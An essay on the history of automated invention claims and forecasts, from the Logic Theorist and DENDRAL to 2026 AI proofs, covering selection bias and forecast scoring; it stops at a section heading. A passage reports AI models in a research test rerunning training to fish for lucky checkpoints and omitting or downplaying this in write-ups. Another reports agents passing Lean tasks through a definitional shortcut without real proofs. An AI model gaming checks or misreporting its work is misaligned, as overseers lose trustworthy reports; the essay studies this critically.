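# Past claims of automated invention and what they predicted about machine-driven research

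## What was claimed, and how a claim can be checked against later events

Since 1956, computer scientists have built programs to do work that people usually consider creative or expert, such as proving theorems, working out the structure of molecules, finding laws in tables of measurements, and designing electronic circuits. Many of these programs came with an *automated invention claim*, a public statement that credits a machine with a discovery, design or proof that would count as creative or expert work from a person. People have made such claims in every decade since the first, often with predictions about what machines would do next, and enough time has passed to see what became of most of them.

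The old claims matter again because AI systems now do a growing share of research, including research on AI. Nearly half of the roughly 600 scientists surveyed for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) use some form of AI every day. In November 2026 the news agency AP (2026) reported an independent group's finding that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was building its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. Legislators, funders and scientists have to decide how far to believe such announcements and the predictions for specific dates that come with them.

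### Claims, forecasts and outcomes

A claim is a statement that something has already happened, such as a particular program proving a particular theorem. The evidence exists when the claim is announced, even if nobody outside the laboratory can see it. A forecast is a statement about what machines will do by some date, and it can't be settled until that date arrives. The outcome is what happened afterwards, meaning whether a claimed result held up and led to anything further, or whether and when a forecast event occurred.

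A claim about what a machine has done can be true without predicting what it will do later. Suppose a theorem prover has ten choices at each step of a proof. There are then 100,000 possible five-step sequences and ten billion possible ten-step sequences. If the machine can search all the five-step sequences in a second, it needs more than a day to search all the ten-step ones. Its makers could truthfully announce a list of five-step proofs, but nobody could tell from the list whether the method would ever prove theorems that mathematicians care about.

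A forecast can be right about what will happen and wrong about when. If someone predicts that machines will do something within ten years and it takes forty, the forecaster was right that machines could do it, but anyone who planned around the date was off by thirty years. The forecaster's admirers tend to mention only that the machines succeeded, and critics only that the date was wrong.

Claims, forecasts and outcomes often appear in the same document. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published in September, reported that OpenAI had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The document also set a new goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI therefore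 set the goal, defined the terms and took the measurements itself. Two months later, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported further OpenAI figures, which showed that agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. These figures don't contradict the September claim, because the intern works under direction and the 46% counts unaided work. But they do show that the agents could not be relied on to complete a few hours of research alone.

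The wording of a claim can also change when others repeat it. OpenAI wrote that its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays of effort" for every workday of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported this as more than three days of research *output*. Effort is an input, and it includes days that agents spend on dead ends. A similar problem arises in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had produced a computer-checked proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. But most people who speak of "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the version with no such force, as Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*.

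Sometimes outsiders cannot see key evidence for a claim. The analysis behind the AP story, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR, which evaluates AI systems, did see that evidence, and its conclusion may well be right, but everyone else can check only part of the reasoning.

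### Search, and the human share

Most of the programs behind these claims work by search. Each has a way of writing down candidate solutions, a way of making new candidates from old ones, and a test. Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, argued that scientific discovery is ordinary problem solving by selective search and needs no special theory. The search is selective because it uses *heuristics*, rules of thumb that steer it towards promising options without guaranteeing success. One such rule is to multiply two columns of measurements if one rises while the other falls, and check whether the product stays constant. Applied to the pressure and volume of a gas at a fixed temperature, this rule finds Boyle's law.

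The program finds the law because somebody had already made a table with the two relevant columns. Choosing the *representation*, the form in which a problem and its possible solutions are written for a program, can be most of the difficulty. Epstein argues in *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery* that discovery becomes nearly effortless once the representation is right. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) describes an objection that David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter raised against the discovery programs of Simon and Langley. They objected that the modellers had prepared the inputs in hindsight, including only the relevant data and arranging it so that the heuristics would work, which meant that people had done the hard part before the program started. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't rule out crediting the programs with discoveries,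 since human scientists also inherit most of their concepts and notation and still get credit for their results. It does show that some of the credit belongs to the people who prepared the inputs.

Search produces far more bad candidates than good ones, so someone or something has to sort them. An *automatic checker* is a simulator, proof checker, experiment or test that scores a candidate without human judgement. Without one, a person picks out the interesting output, and that person's taste becomes part of the result. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that even FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, recent systems that have found new mathematical constructions and algorithms, depend on a person to formulate the problem and supply an efficient way to score answers. Checkers can also miss errors. Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step, cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author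 intended. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe one group of AI agents in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed through a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof.

The *human share* of a result consists of choosing the problem, the representation and the starting point, and filtering the output. It rarely falls to zero. Adam, a robot that ran its own experiments on yeast, produced knowledge that no human had given it, but its builders had designed its model of the organism, its experimental methods and its range of possible hypotheses in advance. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Ross King, who led the work on Adam, calls for a full log of who selected the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, repaired failures and interpreted the result. Replacing a reagent bottle should count for little in such a log, and supplying a decisive idea should count for a lot. Most scientists who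 use AI today would appear in such a log often. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that scientists developing a specific research question typically bring the question themselves and ask ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

*Rediscovery* means reaching a result that people, usually the system's designers, already know. King grants that it can help show competence but does not accept it as evidence of creativity, because the answer may have come from the design of the test or the data. Critics of the early programs worried about what the designers knew. Most of today's systems are large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text that can write prose, code and proofs. Their training text may contain the answer without anyone knowing.

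The problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind show how easily a known result can be mistaken for a new one. In October 2025 an online index listed 1,105 of them, 685 as open, but many solutions are scattered through old papers. In their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used the model to find published solutions to ten problems that the index had not marked as solved. This was useful literature search, and they presented it as such. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) mentions Erdős Problem 397 among those for which an AI model produced a proof in January 2026, but the problem turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

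### How selection misleads

Suppose a program solves 0.5% of the problems it is given, and its makers try it on 1,000. On average it solves five. The chance that it solves none is about 0.7% (0.995^1,000), so the makers have a better than 99% chance of at least one success to announce. Those successes would be real, but a program that solves half of what it tries could produce the same five in about ten attempts. Readers can't tell the two programs apart if the announcement leaves out the number of attempts. Someone who tries the programs on new problems will quickly see the difference, since the first one fails 199 times in 200.

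A *selected result* is a success reported without the other attempts it was picked from. The *denominator* is the total number of attempts, which such a report omits.

Google DeepMind researchers did report how many problems they attempted when they ran Aletheia, an AI research agent, on 700 Erdős problems that the index listed as open. Aletheia produced 212 candidate solutions. People graded 200 of them and found 63 correct and 13 meaningful. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that eight of the 13 were already in the literature and five seemed new, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts four problems solved. Four in 700 is 0.57%, close to the rate of the imaginary program above. This rate is uncertain because the 700 relies on the index's labels, and nobody knows how many of the problems were really open. *From Solvers to Research* raises this problem for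 the ratio of 13 to 700, and adds that the 13 includes both new and retrieved solutions.

A system that solves four open problems can still be valuable even if its success rate is low. When its answers take little effort to check, it makes sense to run it on every problem. When people have to do the checking, the same success rate quickly takes up a lot of their time.

Judging a claimed success also requires knowing how often ordinary work meets the same standard. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that wrote a paper that passed the first round of peer review at a machine learning workshop. To its credit, the abstract gives the workshop's acceptance rate, 70%. A typical submission would therefore have about a 70% chance of passing, and at least one of three such submissions would pass about 97% of the time.

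AI systems can select favorable results themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and asked for a new training technique to rival one from a recent human paper that neither had seen. The better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 15% of the human technique's gains after an adjustment for its slower training. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, so that random variation would sometimes make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model during training), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The human reviewers caught this because they could read the transcripts.

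The best protection is to fix the list of problems before anyone tries them, so that later successes, minor or major, can be reported as a share of all the problems on the list. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) does this for the open Erdős problems that seemed hardest and most interesting. Its author had earlier criticised the full index as a measure of AI progress, because many of the problems that AI had solved were obscure and could be solved with small changes to well-known techniques. The author calls the AI solutions of a few others, including the unit distance conjecture, a watershed.

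### Scoring a forecast

For forecasts the corresponding idea is *calibration*: agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. The usual way to put a number on a set of forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Forecasting 50% for every event gives a score of 0.25.

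If someone makes three forecasts at 90% and one comes true, their Brier score, where lower is better, is (0.01 + 0.81 + 0.81) / 3, or 0.54. That is more than twice the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. Someone who said one third each time would have scored (0.44 + 0.11 + 0.11) / 3, or 0.22. The second forecaster had no idea which of the three would happen, but did much better by not being overconfident. The comparison is a little unfair, since only hindsight reveals that one third was the right number. Before the event, a forecaster has to take it from a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one, and people can argue for a long time about which cases belong in it.

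Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives honest probabilities the best expected score. If an event's true probability is q and a forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where lower is better. The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away from q in either direction.

Old forecasts about AI are hard to score this way. Hardly any came with a probability, so the grader has to supply one, and the choice affects the result. Reading the three forecasts above as 70% instead of 90% lowers the score from 0.54 to 0.36. There are also few forecasts to score. If three events are independent, a calibrated forecaster who gives each a 90% chance would see one or none happen less than 3% of the time. But forecasts that one group makes in one year from one theory of how machines will improve tend to fail together, so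 such a result is weaker evidence of poor calibration than that figure suggests. The score also treats an event that happens a month late the same as one that never happens. A forecaster can avoid this by giving probabilities for several dates, which OpenAI's goal for March 2028, for example, does not include.

### The seven cases

The table gives seven automated invention claims roughly as their makers or supporters put them. For the first, the number of problems attempted is unusually clear, because the Logic Theorist's makers tested the program on the first 52 theorems of one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. *Executable Archaeology* (2026), a study that got the program running again, used the same list.

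| Year | System | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Logic Theorist | A program proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica* |
| From 1965 | DENDRAL | A program worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data as well as expert chemists |
| 1976–1983 | AM and EURISKO | Programs discovered mathematical concepts, and later new heuristics of their own |
| Late 1970s–1987 | BACON | A program found scientific laws in numerical data by heuristic search |
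| 1990s–2003 | Genetic programming (John Koza) | Programs that evolve by selection and recombination produced designs to match patented human inventions |
| 1990s and 2019 | Creativity Machine and DABUS (Stephen Thaler) | Neural networks conceived inventions with no human inventor |
| 2009 | Adam | A robot formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them and found new knowledge |

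## The Logic Theorist and the ten-year forecasts of Simon and Newell

In January 1956 Herbert Simon told his students, "Over Christmas Allen Newell and I invented a thinking machine." He meant the Logic Theorist, a program he had designed with Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw, who both worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. No computer had run it yet. David Moews and Jeff Shrager recount in *Executable Archaeology* that Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students first acted out the parts of the program by hand. RAND's JOHNNIAC computer produced the first machine proof that August.

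The group started with chess, then considered geometry, and settled on logic because it did not require simulating diagrams and eyesight. The first human contribution was therefore to choose a subject that a computer could represent.

### How it proved theorems

The theorems belong to propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by words like "or" and "implies". Below, p → q means "p implies q", p ∨ q means "p or q (or both)", and ¬p means "not p". *Principia Mathematica* defines p → q as ¬p ∨ q and starts from five axioms. The Logic Theorist had those axioms, plus every theorem that came earlier in the book than the one it was working on, and a few methods for using them:

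- Substitution: put other expressions in place of the variables in a known theorem, and see whether the result is the goal.
- Detachment: to prove q, find a known theorem of the form p → q and make p the new goal.
- Chaining: to prove p → r, find a known theorem p → q and make q → r the new goal, or do the same from the other end.

Detachment and chaining work backwards from the theorem to something that would be enough to prove it. The program tried substitution first on each goal, since a match would end the search. If nothing matched, it created new goals and tried substitution on those. It skipped known theorems that didn't resemble the goal in overall form, and it stopped creating new goals after a fixed amount of work (50 substitution attempts in the 1956 version).

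The 1956 program's proof of theorem \*2.55 illustrates its method. The theorem, ¬p → ((p ∨ q) → q), means that if p is false and at least one of p and q is true, then q is true.

1. Substitution into the known theorems doesn't produce the goal.
2. The program tries detachment. By the definition of →, the goal is the same as ¬¬p ∨ (¬(p ∨ q) ∨ q). Axiom \*1.5 is (A ∨ (B ∨ C)) → (B ∨ (A ∨ C)), and its right-hand side fits the goal if A is ¬(p ∨ q), B is ¬¬p and C is q. It is therefore enough to prove the left-hand side, ¬(p ∨ q) ∨ (¬¬p ∨ q).
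3. The program tries substitution on this new goal. Theorem \*2.53, (p ∨ q) → (¬p → q), is the same formula in different notation, so the proof is complete.

The proof is this short because \*2.53 was available. Whitehead and Russell had ordered their theorems so that each follows fairly easily from earlier ones, and the program could use all the earlier ones, including those it had failed to prove. A later version, from 1963, failed to prove \*2.53 and then used it to prove \*2.55. A good score on the list therefore shows that the program could prove many theorems when given the ones before them in Whitehead and Russell's order.

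### The score in 1957 and in 2026

Newell and Simon wrote in May 1956 that their hand simulations suggested the Logic Theorist would prove the theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*. On the JOHNNIAC it proved 38 of the first 52, or 73%. Its makers explained that their methods could never prove \*2.13, so more computing time would not have been enough to prove all of the other 14.

Almost all of this was rediscovery. The exception was \*2.85, which is not among the 52. The program found a shorter proof of it than the one in the book. Russell "responded with delight" when Simon showed it to him. A January 1958 working paper on the new proof lists "L. T." as first author.

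Shrager published the first reconstruction in the March 2026 version of *Executable Archaeology*. He ran the 1963 code, which Einar Stefferud had published for teaching, and it proved 16 of 23 theorems, some from later chapters. Shrager had to write an interpreter for the program's obsolete language, IPL-V, and got stuck when the program no longer crashed but still behaved oddly. The language models Gemini and Claude read thousands of lines of output for him, Claude compared his code with a deck of punched cards from 1962, and a one-line fix followed.

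The November version has better numbers. Moews ran two generations of the program on the original 52 theorems. The 1956 design proved 40, and the 1963 code proved 33, plus two doubtful cases. The 1956 design needed repairs first because, as published, it could loop forever and could recognise that a proof existed but not print it.

Moews also found that the 1963 code chains incorrectly. From "q is equivalent to r" and "r implies s" it concludes "q is equivalent to s", which doesn't follow. The March paper's featured proof, that p is equivalent to p ∨ p, relies on this step. Its printed trace goes from "p is equivalent to p" and "p implies p ∨ p" to the conclusion. The same step would "prove" that p is equivalent to p ∨ q, which is false. The featured theorem is true but its proof is invalid, so 16 is slightly too high. The program had no separate checker that could have caught the error.

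### The forecasts

Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957. The text was joint work, and Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published it two months later. It contains an automated invention claim, that there were now "machines that think, that learn and that create". It also contains four forecasts, each for "within ten years":

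1. A digital computer will hold the title of "world's chess champion", provided that the rules allow it to compete.
2. A digital computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A digital computer will "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Psychologists will express most of their theories as computer programs, or as qualitative statements about such programs.

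The ten years ended in November 1967. Simon and Newell's fifth prediction, that machines would handle every kind of problem the human mind had been applied to, had no date beyond "a visible future". They gave no probability for any of the five. The music forecast is hard to score because they didn't specify which critics, or how many, had to agree.

The chess forecast is much easier to judge. According to AGIRecord, an anonymous online catalogue of AI predictions, the strongest programs of 1968 played well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in May 1997, which makes the forecast 30 years late. Someone could argue that it came true in 1996, when Deep Blue won a single game against him, or in 2006, when a program running on an ordinary computer beat the next champion. The forecast was therefore 29 to 39 years late, a narrow range for one this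 old, because chess has rules and a recognised champion.

### Which theorem counts?

The first serious candidate for fulfilling the theorem forecast is the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. People had suspected this since 1852. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to nearly 2,000 special cases and used about 1,200 hours of computer time to check them. The theorem is important and nobody could have finished that proof by hand, but Appel and Haken, not the computer, had the idea for it.

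The Robbins conjecture is the better match for what Simon and Newell seem to have had in mind. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether a certain set of three equations is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Good mathematicians failed to settle the question. In October 1996 EQP, a theorem prover that William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that the equations are enough after about eight days of searching. People still contributed a good deal. Steve Winker had shown earlier that proving a simpler condition would be enough, and EQP proved that condition. The result fits the forecast's word "important" less well, since few mathematicians outside the area needed it.

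### The Erdős problems

After 1996, the next group of claims came from large language models, and one of the first was wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Sawhney and Sellke had found those ten solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the index of problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

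The episode was good evidence that OpenAI staff were careless with the word "unsolved", but it was little evidence of what the model could do, because Sawhney and Sellke had been using it as a search engine. Many people still concluded that language models could not do new mathematics, and later results undermined that conclusion. In November 2025 the same two mathematicians solved Problem 848 with GPT-5 supplying a key step. In January 2026 a newer model produced a proof for Problem 728, which another AI system then translated into Lean. Failures also continued, as the Aletheia run on 700 problems showed. In May 2026, seven months after Weil's post, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls it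 the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved.

### The proofs of 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of results produced by an unreleased model. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a count of 372, while Williams gives 706. Both figures count only results, so they don't show how many problems OpenAI tried. People contributed little to each proof. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

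The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it unless P = NP. A formal version in Lean accompanies the proof. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the conjecture for many years. She said that the argument centred on a "completely new bizarre code" and that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. After word of the proof spread, three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026).

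The labour was divided differently in the work on 3SUM, released a day earlier. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and strengthened. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that no algorithm could do this in substantially fewer than n² steps, and they had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* refutes the assumption with an algorithm whose exponent is 1.9992. It also refutes the parallel assumption about shortest paths in networks, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. The practical gain is negligible, since for a billion numbers the 3SUM algorithm saves less than 2% of the steps, before any overhead. The result matters because hardness arguments built on the old assumption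 no longer stand.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. He credits himself with bringing together two ideas from a simplified setting and finding the right place to apply them. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Among other steps, he credits Claude with choosing the length of a chain of constructions at the heart of the argument. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes his timeline of the work, which starts with one of OpenAI's results of October 6 and ends on November 16. The human share was much larger than for most of OpenAI's results,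 because an expert steered the model throughout.

Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Volunteers checked the code within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies that the code compiles, that it proves the standard formal statement, and that several independently written proof checkers accept it. Two of those checkers come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof. This test is far stricter than anything available in 1956, and it answers the worry, raised by the 1963 code, that bad steps could go unnoticed. Aaronson (2026) observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had needed to retract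 an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. He expects mathematicians to take years to understand the proof.

Forecasters expected this proof too late, the opposite of Simon and Newell's error. A week before the announcement, Metaculus users put a proof of the hypothesis in 2035, and in July they had put it in the 2040s. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The 2035 and 2050 dates were off by 9 and 24 years. Mowshowitz adds that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035.

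Most of the results on this list are statements that people had posed in advance. In some cases the machine also found the statement. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, failed, and produced a different new result as a by-product. A bigger case concerns multiplying two n × n matrices. The number of steps needed grows like n to some power, which researchers had been trying to determine since the late 1960s. Many were confident that the power was 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reported that OpenAI's model showed in October that 9/4 is enough, and in November that no smaller power is enough.

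### The score

The table counts calendar years from the 1967 deadline.

| What "discover" has to mean | First event that fits | Years late |
|---|---|---|
| A computer does an indispensable part of the proof | Four colour theorem, 1976 | 9 |
| A computer finds the decisive proof of a statement that people had posed | Robbins conjecture, 1996 | 29 |
| The same, by a general-purpose system | Erdős Problem 848, 2025 (with two mathematicians) | 58 |
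| The same, for a famous problem | Unit distance conjecture, then the Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | 59 |
| A computer finds both the statement and its proof | Matrix multiplication exponent, 2026 | 59 |

The date of the predicted event varies by 50 years depending on how one word is read, which is more than the error in the chess forecast. If the earliest date is used, Simon and Newell look too optimistic by a factor of two, since the event took 19 years instead of ten. If the latest is used, they were off by a factor of seven.

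Simon and Newell's own usage supports the second row. They credited the Logic Theorist with discovering proofs of theorems that Whitehead and Russell had already stated, so they can't have thought that discovery required a new statement. They did think the program had to find the argument, which the computer of 1976 did not do. On that reading, the forecast was off by 29 years, almost the same as for chess. One can still doubt that the Robbins conjecture was "important", and a strict reader who rejects it has to wait until 2026. On every reading, nothing fitting the forecast had happened by 1967.

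### What the 1956 method contributed

The programs that eventually fulfilled the forecasts used very little of the Logic Theorist's method. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang outperformed the Logic Theorist at its own task with an IBM 704 program that followed a systematic procedure with no rules of thumb. It proved more than 200 theorems from *Principia* in about three minutes of computing. Deep Blue also won by examining about 200 million positions a second, whereas Simon and Newell had hoped for selective search.

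The Robbins proof came from a different branch of logic. The Logic Theorist, as published in 1956, could loop forever partly because it sometimes replaced a variable with an expression containing that variable. Correctly matching two formulas that both contain free variables requires an algorithm called unification. John Alan Robinson published it in 1965, though Jacques Herbrand's doctoral thesis had essentially contained it decades earlier. Provers such as EQP depend on it.

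The language models of 2026 learned from text and from trial and error, and nobody wrote down their rules of thumb. They do often work backwards. A Lean proof often applies a known theorem to the goal, which leaves smaller goals to prove, as the Logic Theorist did with axiom \*1.5. But mathematicians had always worked that way, and Newell had taken courses from George Pólya, whose book *How to Solve It* taught students to start from what they want to prove. The resemblance therefore probably comes more from mathematicians' common practice than from the Logic Theorist's influence.

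The Logic Theorist's clearest influence was on programming. To write it, its makers invented languages built around lists of symbols. John McCarthy acknowledged that one of these prompted the list processing in Lisp, which became the main language of AI research for decades. Newell and Simon also turned the program into a theory of how people solve problems, and the program influenced cognitive psychology more than mathematics.

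## DENDRAL and the expert systems

The Logic Theorist worked from five axioms and a few general methods. In 1965, with two years left on Simon and Newell's ten-year forecasts, Edward Feigenbaum, a former doctoral student of Simon's, started a very different kind of program at Stanford University. He wanted to use a real scientific problem to study how people get from data to a hypothesis. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, suggested working out the structure of molecules from the output of a mass spectrometer. Lederberg was involved in NASA's plans to look for life on Mars, where the instruments might find compounds that weren't listed in any existing library.

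The DENDRAL program owed its success to detailed knowledge of one area of chemistry. Four of its makers later wrote in *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993) that competence comes mostly from specific knowledge, and that a simple method of inference is enough to use it. In the 1980s, companies used this idea to build thousands of *expert systems*, programs that apply rules obtained from human specialists.

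### From a spectrum to a structure

A mass spectrometer breaks molecules apart with a beam of electrons and sorts the charged fragments by mass. The chemist gets the mass and abundance of each fragment and has to work out which molecule would break into those pieces. The formula alone is usually not enough to identify the molecule, because the same atoms can join in many ways.

*HEURISTIC DENDRAL*, by Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, describes how DENDRAL took a spectrum and a formula and produced a list of plausible structures. The program worked in three stages. Suppose the formula is C₅H₁₀O, which has a mass of 86, and the spectrum has peaks at 43, 58 and 71.

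1. **Planning.** Rules obtained from chemists turn features of the spectrum into constraints. One rule detects ketones, molecules in which a C=O group sits between two other carbon atoms. Ketones tend to break on one side of that group or the other, and the group stays with the fragment that the instrument records. The group has a mass of 28, so the two fragments together weigh as much as the whole molecule plus 28. Here 43 + 71 = 114 = 86 + 28, and the program concludes that the molecule is a ketone.
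2. **Generation.** The program lists every structure that fits the formula and the constraints, each exactly once. There are three ketones with this formula.
3. **Testing.** The program predicts a spectrum for each candidate and compares it with the real one.

| Candidate | Predicted peaks from breaks beside C=O | Predicted peak at 58? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentan-2-one | 43 and 71 | Yes |
| 3-methylbutan-2-one | 43 and 71 | No |
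| Pentan-3-one | 57 | No |

The peak at 58 appears when a hydrogen atom moves to the oxygen as the molecule breaks. Only one candidate, pentan-2-one, has a hydrogen in the right place, so it ranks first.

A chemist would solve this example at a glance. Lindsay and colleagues print a session with a harder one, C₁₂H₁₄O, using CONGEN, the part of DENDRAL that generates structures. The chemist supplied ten facts about the molecule, including that it has a C=O group in a five-membered ring and no methyl groups. CONGEN first treated some groups of atoms as single units, which gave 18 arrangements. It then expanded the units back into atoms, which gave 47 complete structures for the chemist to choose from.

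The most original part of the system was how it generated candidate structures. Lederberg had devised an algorithm that lists every way of joining a set of atoms without rings. Others later extended it to rings and proved that it lists each structure exactly once. A structure could therefore be missing from the list only because a stated constraint excluded it, whereas few human chemists can give such a reason for every structure they didn't consider.

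DENDRAL required a lot of human work. Lederberg and his colleagues had to invent the generator, and the rules came from the laboratory of Carl Djerassi, a leading expert on mass spectrometry. When Lederberg showed him an early version, Djerassi "saw how stupid the program was", but also that it ran. He assigned chemists to improve it, and one of them, Alan Duffield, worked with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan almost every day. Buchanan routinely asked what the chemist knew about a problem that was missing from the program. Adding the answers took thousands of hours, and the program ended up with roughly 50 rules for interpreting the spectra of particular families of compounds, among other additions.

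### How good was it?

Lindsay and colleagues, who had good reason to judge DENDRAL favourably, wrote that the full system rivalled non-expert chemists on the classes of compounds for which it had the necessary knowledge. But people often say that it matched expert chemists, and King credits it with expert-level performance in a specialised domain.

No single version of DENDRAL ran on all the problems that the project worked on, so there is no overall success rate. The Stanford group used CONGEN a few dozen times, on problems such as identifying insect secretions and compounds in the body fluids of patients with suspected genetic disorders. In an informal check, they gave CONGEN the constraints printed in about a dozen published papers. It often found structures that fitted the constraints but weren't mentioned in the paper. Further experiments showed that the chemist had picked the right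 structure in every case but one, and in that case the chemist agreed that he had overlooked a few possibilities.

This is decent evidence that the program could catch gaps in a chemist's reasoning, but also that the gaps rarely mattered. Lindsay and colleagues explain why so few chemists wanted the help. The program was most useful when it returned between about a dozen and a hundred candidates. If it returned only a handful, the chemist could probably have managed alone, and if it returned a thousand, the problem was hardly any closer to a solution.

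After more than 15 years of work, Stanford licensed the programs to a company that sold software to chemists. By 1993 the complete system no longer ran, because too few people used it for anyone to maintain it. Its makers guessed at ten reasons so few people used it, including cost, the time needed to learn it, and the attitude that "Machines can't think; that's my job". They admitted they didn't know why some of its strengths had failed to sell.

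### Rules learned from examples

Questioning chemists was slow, so the group wrote a second program, Meta-DENDRAL, to find the rules itself. It took molecules with known structures, together with their spectra, and produced rules for how molecules of that kind break. In *Beyond Heuristic DENDRAL*, Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg divide the work into three parts: explaining each spectrum, finding explanations that several spectra share, and fitting these into the existing theory.

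Explaining one spectrum requires a large search. A molecule with b bonds has 2^b − 1 possible combinations of breaks, which is 1,023 for ten bonds and more than a million for twenty, without counting the ways atoms can move between fragments. The program used heuristics to narrow the search. If a fragment's mass didn't appear in the spectrum, the program did not search for further breaks in that fragment. It also allowed only one group of atoms to move after each break, so at that stage it could not have found the cases chemists already knew of in which two or three hydrogen atoms move.

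The developers of Meta-DENDRAL first tested it on families of compounds whose rules chemists already knew, and it rediscovered those rules. They then applied it to three families of steroids, the mono-, di- and triketoandrostanes, and it produced rules that nobody had published. Buchanan, Feigenbaum, Lederberg, Djerassi and others published the results in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in 1976.

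Of the claims made for expert systems, this one best deserves to count as automated discovery. The rules were new, specialists could check them against spectra, and they appeared in a journal that chemists read. But they added only a little to a theory that people had built. Chemists chose the steroids and measured the spectra. The designers fixed the notation for molecules and the basic kinds of event, such as a bond breaking or an atom moving, and Buchanan and colleagues say that the program did not invent new ones. It could discover that steroids of a certain type break in a certain place, but not a kind of process that its designers had left out.

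### PROSPECTOR and the molybdenum

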